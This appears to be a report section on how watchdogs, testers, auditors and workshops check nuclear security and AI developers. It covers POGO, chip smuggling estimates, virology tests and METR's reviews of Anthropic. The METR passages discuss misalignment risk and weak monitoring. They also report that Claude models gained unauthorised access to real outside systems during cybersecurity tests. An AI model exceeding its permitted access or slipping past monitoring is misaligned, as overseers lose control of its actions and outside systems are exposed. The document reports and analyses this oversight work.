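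POGO's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2001) claimed that guards at nuclear weapons sites lost more than half of their security exercises. In one, a special forces team "stole" enough uranium for numerous weapons and wheeled it off in a garden cart. The Department of Energy called that test unfair. In exercises at Rocky Flats, near Denver, the guards shot all the employees who were running from the building as well as the attackers, and counted the result as a success. Outsiders cannot check the overall failure rate because the exact figure was classified and most of the people who supplied the estimate were anonymous.

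Bunn and Roth say POGO's reports sometimes provoked congressional hearings. A June 2003 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Government Reform's *Emerging Threats* (2003), took up POGO's work. Its director, Danielle Brian, testified, and the 2001 report went into the record. But the subcommittee's chairman, Christopher Shays, opened with findings from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, which he had asked to examine the same sites. GAO's witness said the department had taken almost two years to update its official estimate of the threat after September 2001. Most sites expected to need another two to five years after receiving the money to meet the new standard. Congress clearly used POGO's work, which puts that claim at level 2, but it would probably have held this hearing anyway because it had GAO's audit.

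Better evidence comes from the department itself. In a 2004 speech to its guards, *Security Police Officer Training Competition*, then energy secretary Spencer Abraham complained of a "reflexive dismissal" of outside ideas and named POGO among the outsiders, though his staff had good reason to leave it out. He announced that nuclear weapons designers would move to computers without removable disks within five years, and that two people would have to control any remaining disks. POGO had recommended both measures in 2001. He also promised to gather nuclear material at fewer sites, another of POGO's proposals. Days later, Brian (2004), in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before the House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee*, said that Abraham and his deputy had been discussing POGO's recommendations with it since January.

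POGO's influence on these plans can reasonably be put at level 2, but no higher, because several other causes could have produced them. NTI describes the plans as a response to problems that GAO, POGO and the news media had all raised. The department had already had trouble with missing classified disks, which might have led it to the new computers anyway. And in 2000, before POGO's report, an earlier secretary, Bill Richardson, had ordered the most dangerous material out of one vulnerable Los Alamos site. Announcing the plans also did not mean they would be fully carried out. Brian produced an internal document showing that officials planned to move only about half of the Los Alamos material over 18 months.

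The response to POGO's other investigation, into commercial nuclear power plants, is the best documented. Guards at these plants began contacting POGO in early 2002. *Nuclear Power Plant Security* reported that guards at only one in four plants were confident of defeating a terrorist attack, and that morale was very low. POGO eventually interviewed more than 150 guards at over 30 plants and checked their accounts with people who tested plant security, current and former federal officials, and contractors. Guards who talk to a watchdog may be unhappier than their colleagues, so the one-in-four figure may not hold for the whole industry.

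The NRC could check the complaints in a way that POGO could not, and it already had many of them on file. According to Meserve, POGO's report prompted it to ask its regional offices to search their files, and they found similar allegations at several plants. The staff then examined the guards' actual working hours over eight weeks. The NRC used these findings in a proposed order on the hours that guards could work.

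This is a strong level 2, because the NRC had no wish to flatter POGO and defended its own record in the same letter. But Meserve also said the agency had been examining POGO's concerns since a Senate hearing in June 2002, and that its orders after September 2001 had already covered many of the issues. Without POGO, rules on guards' hours might well have come later. GAO separately found that NRC inspectors often minimised security problems, for instance by classing them as violations that needed no written reply from the plant.

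According to Bunn and Roth, many officials and industry staff regarded both NCI and POGO as opponents of nuclear power whom no improvement would please. POGO says it takes no position on nuclear power. A group's agenda matters more when readers have to take its figures on trust, as with the failure rate at weapons sites, than when the regulator can check a claim against its own files, as it did with the guards' hours.

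### AI in nuclear licensing

A company that wants to build or run a nuclear reactor must give the regulator thousands of pages of documents explaining why the plant is safe. In *Fission for Algorithms*, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) examined plans to have AI models write some of these documents. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

The investigators' evidence for the plans is public and easy to check. It includes a Microsoft presentation in the NRC's online library, a page on the website of the reactor maker Westinghouse, a trade report on the Idaho National Laboratory, and a press release from Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment. The companies were advertising the practice, so the investigators did not need a leak. They contributed by bringing the announcements together and assessing them with knowledge of nuclear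 licensing.

Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction of harm is an argument, not a finding. They say that preparing a licence application is meant to make engineers reason through the plant's safety, and that a model can produce the text without doing this reasoning. They add that a tiny mistake could have grave consequences later. They also warn that giving commercial models access to sensitive nuclear data could help other states or groups build weapons.

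The companies say engineers will check the drafts. Lloyd's Register, for example, promised documents "ready for review and refinement". So the dispute is largely about whether someone reviewing a fluent draft will catch mistakes as reliably as someone who had to construct the argument. Researchers could test this by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Guerra and Khlaaf go too far when they call it impossible for AI to speed up the work while meeting the purpose of licensing, but until someone runs such a test, the companies' claim that quality will not suffer is just as unproven.

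The AI Now Institute also campaigns for a federal ban on using AI in nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* cites *Fission for Algorithms* in support. The institute therefore has little reason to look for cases where AI saves time safely. This affects its forecasts more than its account of the companies' plans, which is based on the companies' own statements.

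Later, the news site 404 Media asked Khlaaf about Energy Department slides on the subject. In the AI Now Institute's *Atoms for Algorithms*, she calls them more ambitious than anything advertised before, "including the elimination of human intervention". If her reading is right, the assurance about human review would not cover the department's plans. Journalists have evidently found the work useful, but there is no sign that it has changed a licensing decision, and it does not yet reach even level 1 for influence.

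### Counting smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, partly to limit their military use. Because smuggling is hidden, researchers can only estimate how many chips get through. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, judged that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

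The later study, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, used open sources such as press reports and sellers' advertisements. Among advertisements that gave a quantity, those for complete servers offered around 1,200 chips on average, and those for separate cards around 400. The advertisements implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, a powerful chip made by Nvidia, in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers can exaggerate, and two middlemen can advertise the same chips. The stock on sale in December also doesn't show how many chips were smuggled over a year.

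They therefore used a probabilistic model, which gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values instead of a single number. A computer draws a value from each range, combines them into a total, and repeats this many times. The median is the total that half of the runs exceed. The method shows how uncertain the total is but cannot remove the uncertainty, because the ranges are still partly judgement.

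The range matters more here than the median, because the controls mostly worked if 10,000 chips got through but were failing badly if several hundred thousand did. CNAS's press summary, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025), gives the full range but also says that smuggling has likely undermined the controls significantly. That conclusion is fair for the median but not for the bottom of the range.

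More recently, the research group Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached a total equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China had obtained legally or made itself. This running total cannot be compared directly with the CNAS figure, which covers one year, and courts have not yet tested most of the allegations. Epoch AI also made a second estimate from the resale market, but it reuses parts of the CNAS work, so it is not an independent check.

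The count of allegations is more useful because it starts from particular cases. It makes the lowest CNAS figure look less likely, though Epoch AI warns that the true number could be higher or lower than its total. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, also concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect. It sorts smuggling into four stages and 11 tactics. The list might help a novice smuggler, but exporters and customs officers can probably learn more from it than established smugglers can.

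None of this shows that the estimates changed policy. Epoch AI's use of the CNAS figures falls short of level 2 because Epoch AI's staff are researchers, not officials. Congress and the Commerce Department have their own sources on smuggling, including intelligence that think tanks cannot see. Before crediting CNAS with a new rule, one would want to compare the final version with a draft from before June 2025.

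### A test purchase and a leak

A test purchase shows what sellers will actually supply, not just what they advertise. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 companies selling made-to-order DNA had filled a test order that effective screening should have stopped. The result gave supporters of compulsory screening a concrete number to cite, but US screening policy was already changing, so the claim that the test changed the rules is at level 1 at best.

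Journalists investigating military AI have had a clearer response. In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's commercial cloud service. The report drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with insiders. Microsoft had said in May that a review had found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people in Gaza, but it opened another review after the report.

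On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the new review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. The company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own business records but not the customer's data, because of its privacy commitments. The journalists had sources who knew what the data were. Neither side had all the information, which is probably why the May review missed what the reporters found.

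Microsoft's statement puts the case firmly at level 2. The company confirmed an embarrassing report and acted within two months, after its own earlier review had led to no such step. Employees had also been protesting against its contracts with the Israeli military. For the claim to reach level 3, a researcher with access to Microsoft's internal discussions would have to separate the effect of the articles from that of the protests. The effect on the surveillance itself is less certain, because a military customer that loses Microsoft's services can move its data to another provider.

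## Independent checks on AI models and on promises by companies and governments

Non-profit groups investigate what organisations keep quiet, and they also check what organisations present openly. Some test AI models or review developers' arguments that their models are safe. Others track public promises, or rate companies and governments against published criteria. Testers need the developer's cooperation to examine anything beyond the public version of a model. Groups that track promises can work from public documents, but then they can judge only what organisations choose to publish.

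### Testing models on practical virology

SecureBio, a US non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, and academic partners. They wanted to measure practical knowledge, which earlier biology tests mostly missed. Someone who knows the textbook facts about viruses may still be unable to run an experiment, because much of the skill is working out why a procedure failed. Scientists tend to learn this from colleagues, and little of it is in print.

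Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) described the test in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)*. Dozens of virologists contributed to its 322 questions about laboratory problems, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question comes with several statements, and test-takers score only if they pick every true statement and no false one. With five statements, a random guess would succeed 1 time in 32, or about 3% of the time.

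Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts. The virologists scored low partly because the questions were meant to be hard and nearly correct answers earned no credit. In a real laboratory, they could also ask a colleague or repeat the experiment. The results show that o3 could solve difficult written problems better than most specialists, but not how much it would help someone doing laboratory work.

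Newer models have kept a wide lead over experts. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI model Beam was given only the 107 of the full test's 279 questions that don't need images, so its result cannot be compared with the 2025 scores. Beam also took SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons. It scored 61%, the highest of 13 models. SecureBio says a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own fields.

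Scores like these make the tests less useful as a warning, because once models beat nearly all the experts, developers can no longer tell from a higher score whether a new model has crossed a threshold that matters. Testers of other abilities have the same problem. In June 2026, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a Californian non-profit, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

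Developers have used SecureBio's work in decisions about releasing models. OpenAI ran SecureBio's troubleshooting questions on o3 before releasing it. Anthropic ran the virology test, among others, on Claude Opus 4. It released the model in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. The claim that developers used the test is therefore at level 2 on the scale of evidence. It would be harder to show that the test changed Anthropic's decision, because the company also relied on many other tests.

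A trial showed that an AI model can outscore experts on written tests without making beginners noticeably more successful in the laboratory. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models or the internet alone on tasks resembling steps in virus research. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences could be due to chance. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial does not settle how much a current one would help. A high score on a written test is a good reason to run such a trial, which costs far more than the test.

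### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A developer's case for releasing a model depends on more than test scores, and METR also reviews the wider argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company argued that its models probably lacked strong abilities to do harm covertly, that the misbehaviour it knew about was unlikely to do much damage, and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. It also argued that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger. METR's review of this section is a detailed example of a non-profit checking a developer's safety argument, although the section is not specifically about nuclear or biological security.

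In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

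The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

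That phrase is a judgement about the evidence and does not mean METR found a dangerous model. If a misaligned model would probably have passed the same tests, passing them has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should provide little reassurance. METR's agreement also won't hold for long, because a much more capable model would remove the main reason for thinking the risk is low, leaving the safeguards and training in which METR had less confidence.

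Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public affected the verdict by leading METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to discover the mistake. METR could not publish the examples, but it could tell readers that they lowered its confidence in the monitoring. This is useful, though readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.

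Anthropic has since widened METR's access. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report (Akinai 2026). Jurkovic and colleagues agreed to their review before this change, so the new terms did not apply to it.

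Giving outside assessors more access did not give the public more evidence. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

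*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how much such editing can matter. Anthropic's public report said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it hid how close the estimate was to a factor of two. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

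METR's earlier work shows that a reviewer can find errors as well as assess conclusions. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR accepted the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the company's report alone.

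The best evidence that METR's involvement changed something comes from Anthropic. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The account reaches level 2, and it is more credible because it is embarrassing to the company. Anthropic's staff, rather than METR, found the fourth incident, and they found it because they had to hand over their records.

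SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be one. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority is hard to answer, because METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything and Anthropic can end METR's access. The ties are a weaker objection to the October review, since a reviewer who wanted to please the company would be unlikely to call its evidence far from adequate. But outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have been harsher. Relations with developers can also break down, as when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a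 dispute linked to METR.

### Tracking promises

Groups that track promises avoid most of these access problems. At four Nuclear Security Summits between 2010 and 2016, national leaders announced what their own countries would do to protect nuclear material. Two Washington groups, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, checked whether countries kept these promises. Cann, Davenport and Balza (2012) judged in *The Nuclear Security Summit: Assessment of National Commitments* that states had completed about 80% of the pledges they made in 2010.

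This figure is a better measure of whether governments kept their promises than of how much security improved. Governments chose their own pledges, so a cautious one could promise what it already planned to do. A simple count also gives easy and hard pledges the same weight. Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium and had shipped out the last of it by March 2012, which removed a target for thieves. A country that hosted a training course as promised would also be credited with one completed pledge. The trackers often had to rely on governments' own statements. Even so, their reports gave journalists and diplomats a list of who had promised what, and made it harder for a government to quietly drop a pledge.

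In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering safety before release, security and public trust. Apple joined the following year. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores all 16 companies on what they had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 companies scoring zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

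A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that met their criteria. The company might have poor security, or it might have good security that it keeps quiet about, as nuclear operators do with their guards. The researchers recommend that companies disclose, in a way that others can verify, how they meet each commitment. For the security of model weights, a company could let a trusted outsider inspect the details and publish only the conclusion, much as METR does.

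### How an index turns evidence into a rank

An index goes further than a tracker by combining many judgements into one score. NTI has published its Nuclear Security Index since 2012 with the research arm of the Economist Group. The 2023 edition ranks the 22 countries that have at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material on how well they protect it from theft. A separate ranking covers how well countries protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. Researchers answer many questions about each country, mainly using laws, regulations and treaty records, and weight the answers to produce a score from 0 to 100.

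The index is based on published rules and involves no site inspections. In July 2012, six months after the first edition, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. They reached the wall of a building that held much of the US stock of highly enriched uranium. The rules for such sites were already strict, so no one could have foreseen the failure from the index.

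The choice of weights can also decide the order. Suppose an index scores three countries on their written rules and on how their guards perform in exercises:

| Country | Written rules | Exercises | Total if rules count for 70% | Total if rules count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 78 (first) | 62 (third) |
| B | 60 | 80 | 66 (third) | 74 (first) |
| C | 70 | 70 | 70 (second) | 70 (second) |

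Country A falls from first to last although its security has not changed. But a country that scored higher than another on both measures would rank above it whatever the weights.

The ranking of AI companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is fairly robust in this respect, at least near the top. The institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asks a panel of outside experts to grade the companies. The July edition covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading overall scores as 2.66 for Anthropic (a C+), 2.28 for OpenAI (a C) and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (a C), on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

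Anthropic equals or beats every other company in all six areas that the Future of Life Institute graded, so weighting the areas differently would be very unlikely to move it out of first place. The order lower down is less secure. Meta came fourth overall, but two companies below it have better grades for current harms, so a reader who cares most about those harms might rank those two companies higher. The letter grades also exaggerate some differences and hide others. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, while Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 and got the same C+ that a score of 2.3 would have earned.

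Ranking first in the index shows little more than that a company did better than the others. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The index also grades companies rather than particular models, so a security official choosing an AI tool for a reactor or a laboratory should not treat its grades as certification of that tool.

### Whether ratings change behaviour

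Political scientists have studied this question more closely for governments than for companies. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons examined the US State Department's annual ratings of how governments deal with human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the reports covered them, especially after a poor rating. Kelley and Simmons suggest that public ratings work partly because officials care about their reputation, and partly because domestic critics and foreign partners can use the ratings against a government.

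*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments responded similarly to the World Bank's ranking of countries by ease of doing business. They changed their regulations to move up, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, made reaching the top 50 an official goal.

Both ratings came from unusually powerful bodies. The United States can withhold some aid from governments with the lowest trafficking rating, and investors paid attention to the World Bank. NTI has neither advantage, so its index probably has a smaller effect. Researchers could test for an effect using the 2016 edition, which added questions on cyberattacks and reported that 20 countries had no rules requiring nuclear facilities to protect against such attacks. They could check whether countries adopted these rules faster after that edition than before, and faster than they adopted nuclear security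 rules that NTI did not score. Without the second comparison, NTI might get credit for changes that governments made because of IAEA guidance or well-known attacks.

A more basic objection is that organisations respond to ratings by improving their paperwork. Kelley and Simmons measured whether countries passed laws, which is easier than measuring whether fewer people were trafficked. When a ranking matters enough, people also have a reason to manipulate it. The World Bank ended its ranking in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for several countries, including China.

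Independent ratings of AI companies have a mixed record. Five leading companies first answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the December 2025 edition of its index, Cumming (2025) reported for the institute in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The index may well have drawn out information that they would not otherwise have published. But in July 2026 its reviewers said that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The ratings did not prevent this, though the companies might have retreated further without them.

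The highest grade in any area was a B+, for sharing information, and the lowest grades were for existential safety. This could be because companies find it easier to publish documents than to make their models safe, or because the safety problems are simply harder, and the grades alone do not show which explanation is right.

Paperwork has some value, because inspectors can enforce only rules that exist and outsiders can notice when a company abandons a published policy. The objection to scoring paperwork is strongest when an index scores only documents and nobody tests what happens in practice. The American nuclear plants that lost to the NRC's mock attackers in the 1990s had written security plans. An index that included the results of mock attacks would be much harder to satisfy with paperwork, but governments would have to release those results, and few do.

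### Non-profits as outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls must be in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

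The deadlines that Stan lists do not specify what kind of organisation may serve, so a non-profit could apparently qualify. METR is an obvious candidate because it has experience with four of the six companies. Besides its work at Anthropic, it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

However, an audit differs from most of what METR has done. An auditor checks an organisation's conduct against a standard. The companies must hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. If each company also writes its own standards, an auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied with rules that were too weak. METR has been free to say that the argument itself was inadequate, which may be more useful to the public. A contract limited to compliance could prevent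 that.

A non-profit that depended on fees from the companies it audits would have the same reason as a commercial firm to avoid offending them. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September under an unpaid agreement, although Anthropic could review and edit the published summary.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this can be. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly assigned some factories to a system in which auditors were allocated at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The study tested the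 changes together, so it does not show how much each one contributed. Under the White House pledges, companies hire their own auditors, which is closer to the system that produced more false reports.

Non-profits could probably do part of this work well, especially where they have rare expertise, as SecureBio has in biology. They would be more credible if the companies paid into a common fund and someone other than the companies chose the auditor. They would also need the right to publish their conclusions and to say when these rest on evidence the public cannot see. These measures may not be enough for nuclear security, because an auditor checking Anthropic's filter for nuclear conversations would need to know which signs of danger the NNSA had put on its list, which would require permission from both the agency and the company.

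## Workshops between regulators, operators and AI developers

Civil society groups can convene workshops on problems that no single organisation can solve. For example, protecting a nuclear plant from the misuse of an AI model requires the developer's knowledge of the model and the operator's knowledge of the plant. Auditors and watchdogs are less suited to such problems because they usually examine one organisation at a time.

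The VCDNP has held at least seven working meetings on AI and nuclear security since January 2025, six of which are documented well enough to compare.

| Date | Subject | Participants | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AI and the nuclear supply chain | 23 experts, some from national regulators | Existing treaties are adequate, but practical guidance is too slow |
| July and October 2025 (two online meetings) | Misuse of frontier AI against nuclear sites | AI developers and nuclear security experts | Both sides share responsibility and need a standing channel |
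| October 2025 | AI and networked devices in nuclear plants | 20 experts, joined for one session by national regulators | Plants should be able to withstand attacks that they cannot prevent |
| December 2025 | Misuse of frontier AI | Invited experts, followed by a panel with IAEA and INTERPOL staff | The two sides need common terms and more dialogue |
| June 2026 | AI and cybersecurity | Regulators, operators, vendors and AI specialists | Regulators risk falling behind developers, and defenders behind attackers |

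### How a workshop runs

The host first picks a question on which a group can make progress in a day or two. For the project with the Frontier Model Forum, Case Lackner and Kara asked which abilities of frontier AI would most help someone planning theft or sabotage, and how assessing nuclear risks differs from assessing risks to other infrastructure. They also asked which protective measures would work best and who could carry them out. Asking who could act is especially useful, because people can easily ignore a list of risks when nobody is assigned to address them.

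Participants from different fields need some shared knowledge before they can argue productively. The VCDNP commissioned three background papers for its January 2025 workshop, on AI in the nuclear industry, counterfeit parts and international law. The first day opened with presentations of all three, according to VCDNP's *Workshop on the Nexus of Nuclear Security, Artificial Intelligence* (2025). For the Forum project, Case Lackner and Kara also consulted experts individually and in groups. Such consultations can bring out views that people would not voice in front of a regulator or competitor. Before the June 2026 workshop, the VCDNP ran a survey and used the results to start the discussion.

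A workshop's findings depend largely on who attends. The VCDNP's two workshops with Canadian government funding included people from the nuclear industry, laboratories, universities and international organisations on several continents, but no frontier AI developer appears in the published accounts. Developers attended the meetings with the Frontier Model Forum, but those meetings did not cover AI installed in nuclear facilities. In June 2026, vendors and operators discussed installed AI, joined by a panel of AI professionals from other industries. As far as the published accounts show, the VCDNP has not yet brought operators and frontier developers together to discuss the models that operators are installing.

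The VCDNP and the Frontier Model Forum held their December 2025 meeting, and the panel discussion after it, under the Chatham House Rule. Participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. This lets a security manager describe a weakness without being publicly named as the source. The rule does not allow anyone to share classified information, and anonymity makes a workshop's findings harder to check. Case Lackner and Kara write that experts "generally agreed" on some points and that "some experts" had doubts about others. They give no numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether two people had doubts or nearly half the group did.

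Much of the work happens in small groups. At a workshop in October 2025, participants spent the first day on the benefits and risks of AI and networked devices, and the second on possible rules and technical solutions. VCDNP's *Managing Cybersecurity for Nuclear Security in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a June workshop with more panels, in which regulators, vendors and operators each explained their difficulties. Breakout groups then discussed how a regulator can give operators useful guidance on AI without writing detailed rules for one technology.

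On the second day of the October 2025 workshop, national regulators from Europe, Africa, North America and South America commented on the group's draft conclusions, some of them apparently by video. The other meetings seem to have lacked such a review. VCDNP's *Nuclear Security in a Changing World* (2025) describes it as a way to gain additional perspectives. Such a review could also stop experts from recommending something that no regulator could enforce. The VCDNP has not published the draft, so outsiders cannot see whether the regulators changed anything. Publishing the conclusions from before and after the session would take almost no effort and would show what changed.

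The reports on the two Canadian-funded workshops came out about three months after the meetings. The VCDNP then presented its work to officials, most recently at two IAEA conferences in 2026. The VCDNP's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2026) describes one of these events, where a Canadian regulator spoke. A regulator from the United Arab Emirates spoke at the other.

### What the VCDNP's meetings concluded

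After the January 2025 workshop, Case Lackner and Zarka concluded in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain* (2025) that governments do not need a new treaty to deal with AI. The main treaty on protecting nuclear material already directs states to base security on their current evaluation of the threat, so a state that expects attackers to use AI must already plan for it. Treaties also take years or decades to negotiate, and any text about particular AI systems would soon be out of date.

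Case Lackner and Zarka saw a bigger problem in the IAEA's nuclear security guidance, which tells regulators and operators how to meet these duties but had little or nothing on AI. Member states approve the guidance by consensus, which is slow and often keeps the text general. Case Lackner and Zarka therefore suggested a standing working group, run by an international organisation or another body, that would issue guidance continuously.

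Their argument about the treaty is sound, but the treaty's flexibility means that a state with no AI expertise could leave AI out of its threat evaluation and still appear to comply. Case Lackner and Zarka acknowledge that few states have the money and staff to research such threats themselves, which makes freely available guidance more important.

The October 2025 workshop dealt mainly with AI and networked sensors in nuclear plants. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026) argues that highly digital plants should stop aiming to prevent every cyberattack because that is unrealistic. Designers should instead make sure that digital systems cannot interfere with the most basic safety functions. One way is to use passive safety systems, such as cooling that relies on gravity instead of computer-controlled pumps. Operators should also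 be able to return a plant to safe, stable operation soon after an attack.

This approach is easier to apply to a new reactor than to an old one, and the report recommends assessing the two separately. New plants, however, take so long to build that their digital systems may be outdated before they open. The report also recommends that operators include the cost of extra security when they decide whether AI is worth installing, because an operator that counts only the staff hours saved will overestimate the technology's value.

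The meetings with the Frontier Model Forum led to the most debatable conclusion, that the nuclear sector must do more than AI developers to prevent misuse. Case Lackner and Kara argue this because attackers can remove safeguards from downloadable models, and some developers may never add them. Case Lackner and Kara propose that developers stop their models from reconstructing non-public details of a plant, while regulators and operators make sure that security still holds against attackers who use AI to gather and sort information.

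There is also a case for giving developers the larger share. A safeguard on a widely used model helps protect every plant in the world at once, whereas operators must strengthen each site separately, and some have little money to do it. The case depends largely on how far downloadable models lag behind the best models with safeguards. A gap of several years would give operators enough time to improve their defences, but a gap of only a few months would give them little, and the nuclear side would have to prepare anyway.

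The conclusion suits AI developers, whose industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, paid for the meetings. Kara, who co-wrote the report, spoke at the December panel as the Forum's AI safety manager, a post that his biography in the report does not mention. The argument about downloadable models is strong whoever makes it, but a group with different funding should also examine how to divide the work. The Forum's own account is more cautious and describes "substantial uncertainty" about what further measures are necessary and which industry should take them.

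Both accounts also raise the question of how much information about nuclear plants should be public. The Forum points out that openness may have been less risky when people often had to request documents and go through them by hand. But restricting documents would also hinder watchdogs such as Edwin Lyman, who rely on them.

Case Lackner and Kara's main practical proposal is a standing informal channel, with regular meetings where neither side attributes comments to individuals. Developers could explain what new models can do, and regulators could explain which of those abilities would matter at a real plant. The meetings might also gradually build a group of people who understand both fields. A permanent channel makes more sense than a single workshop because each new model can make earlier assessments obsolete.

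### Which recommendations anyone has acted on

The VCDNP has acted on some of its own recommendations. When it launched its supply-chain report in April 2025, Zarka called for more research on how people and AI interact in nuclear facilities. In October 2026, the VCDNP held an online workshop on how these interactions affect the risk from insiders. The January 2026 report recommended that the nuclear sector learn from other industries, and the June workshop included a panel for this purpose.

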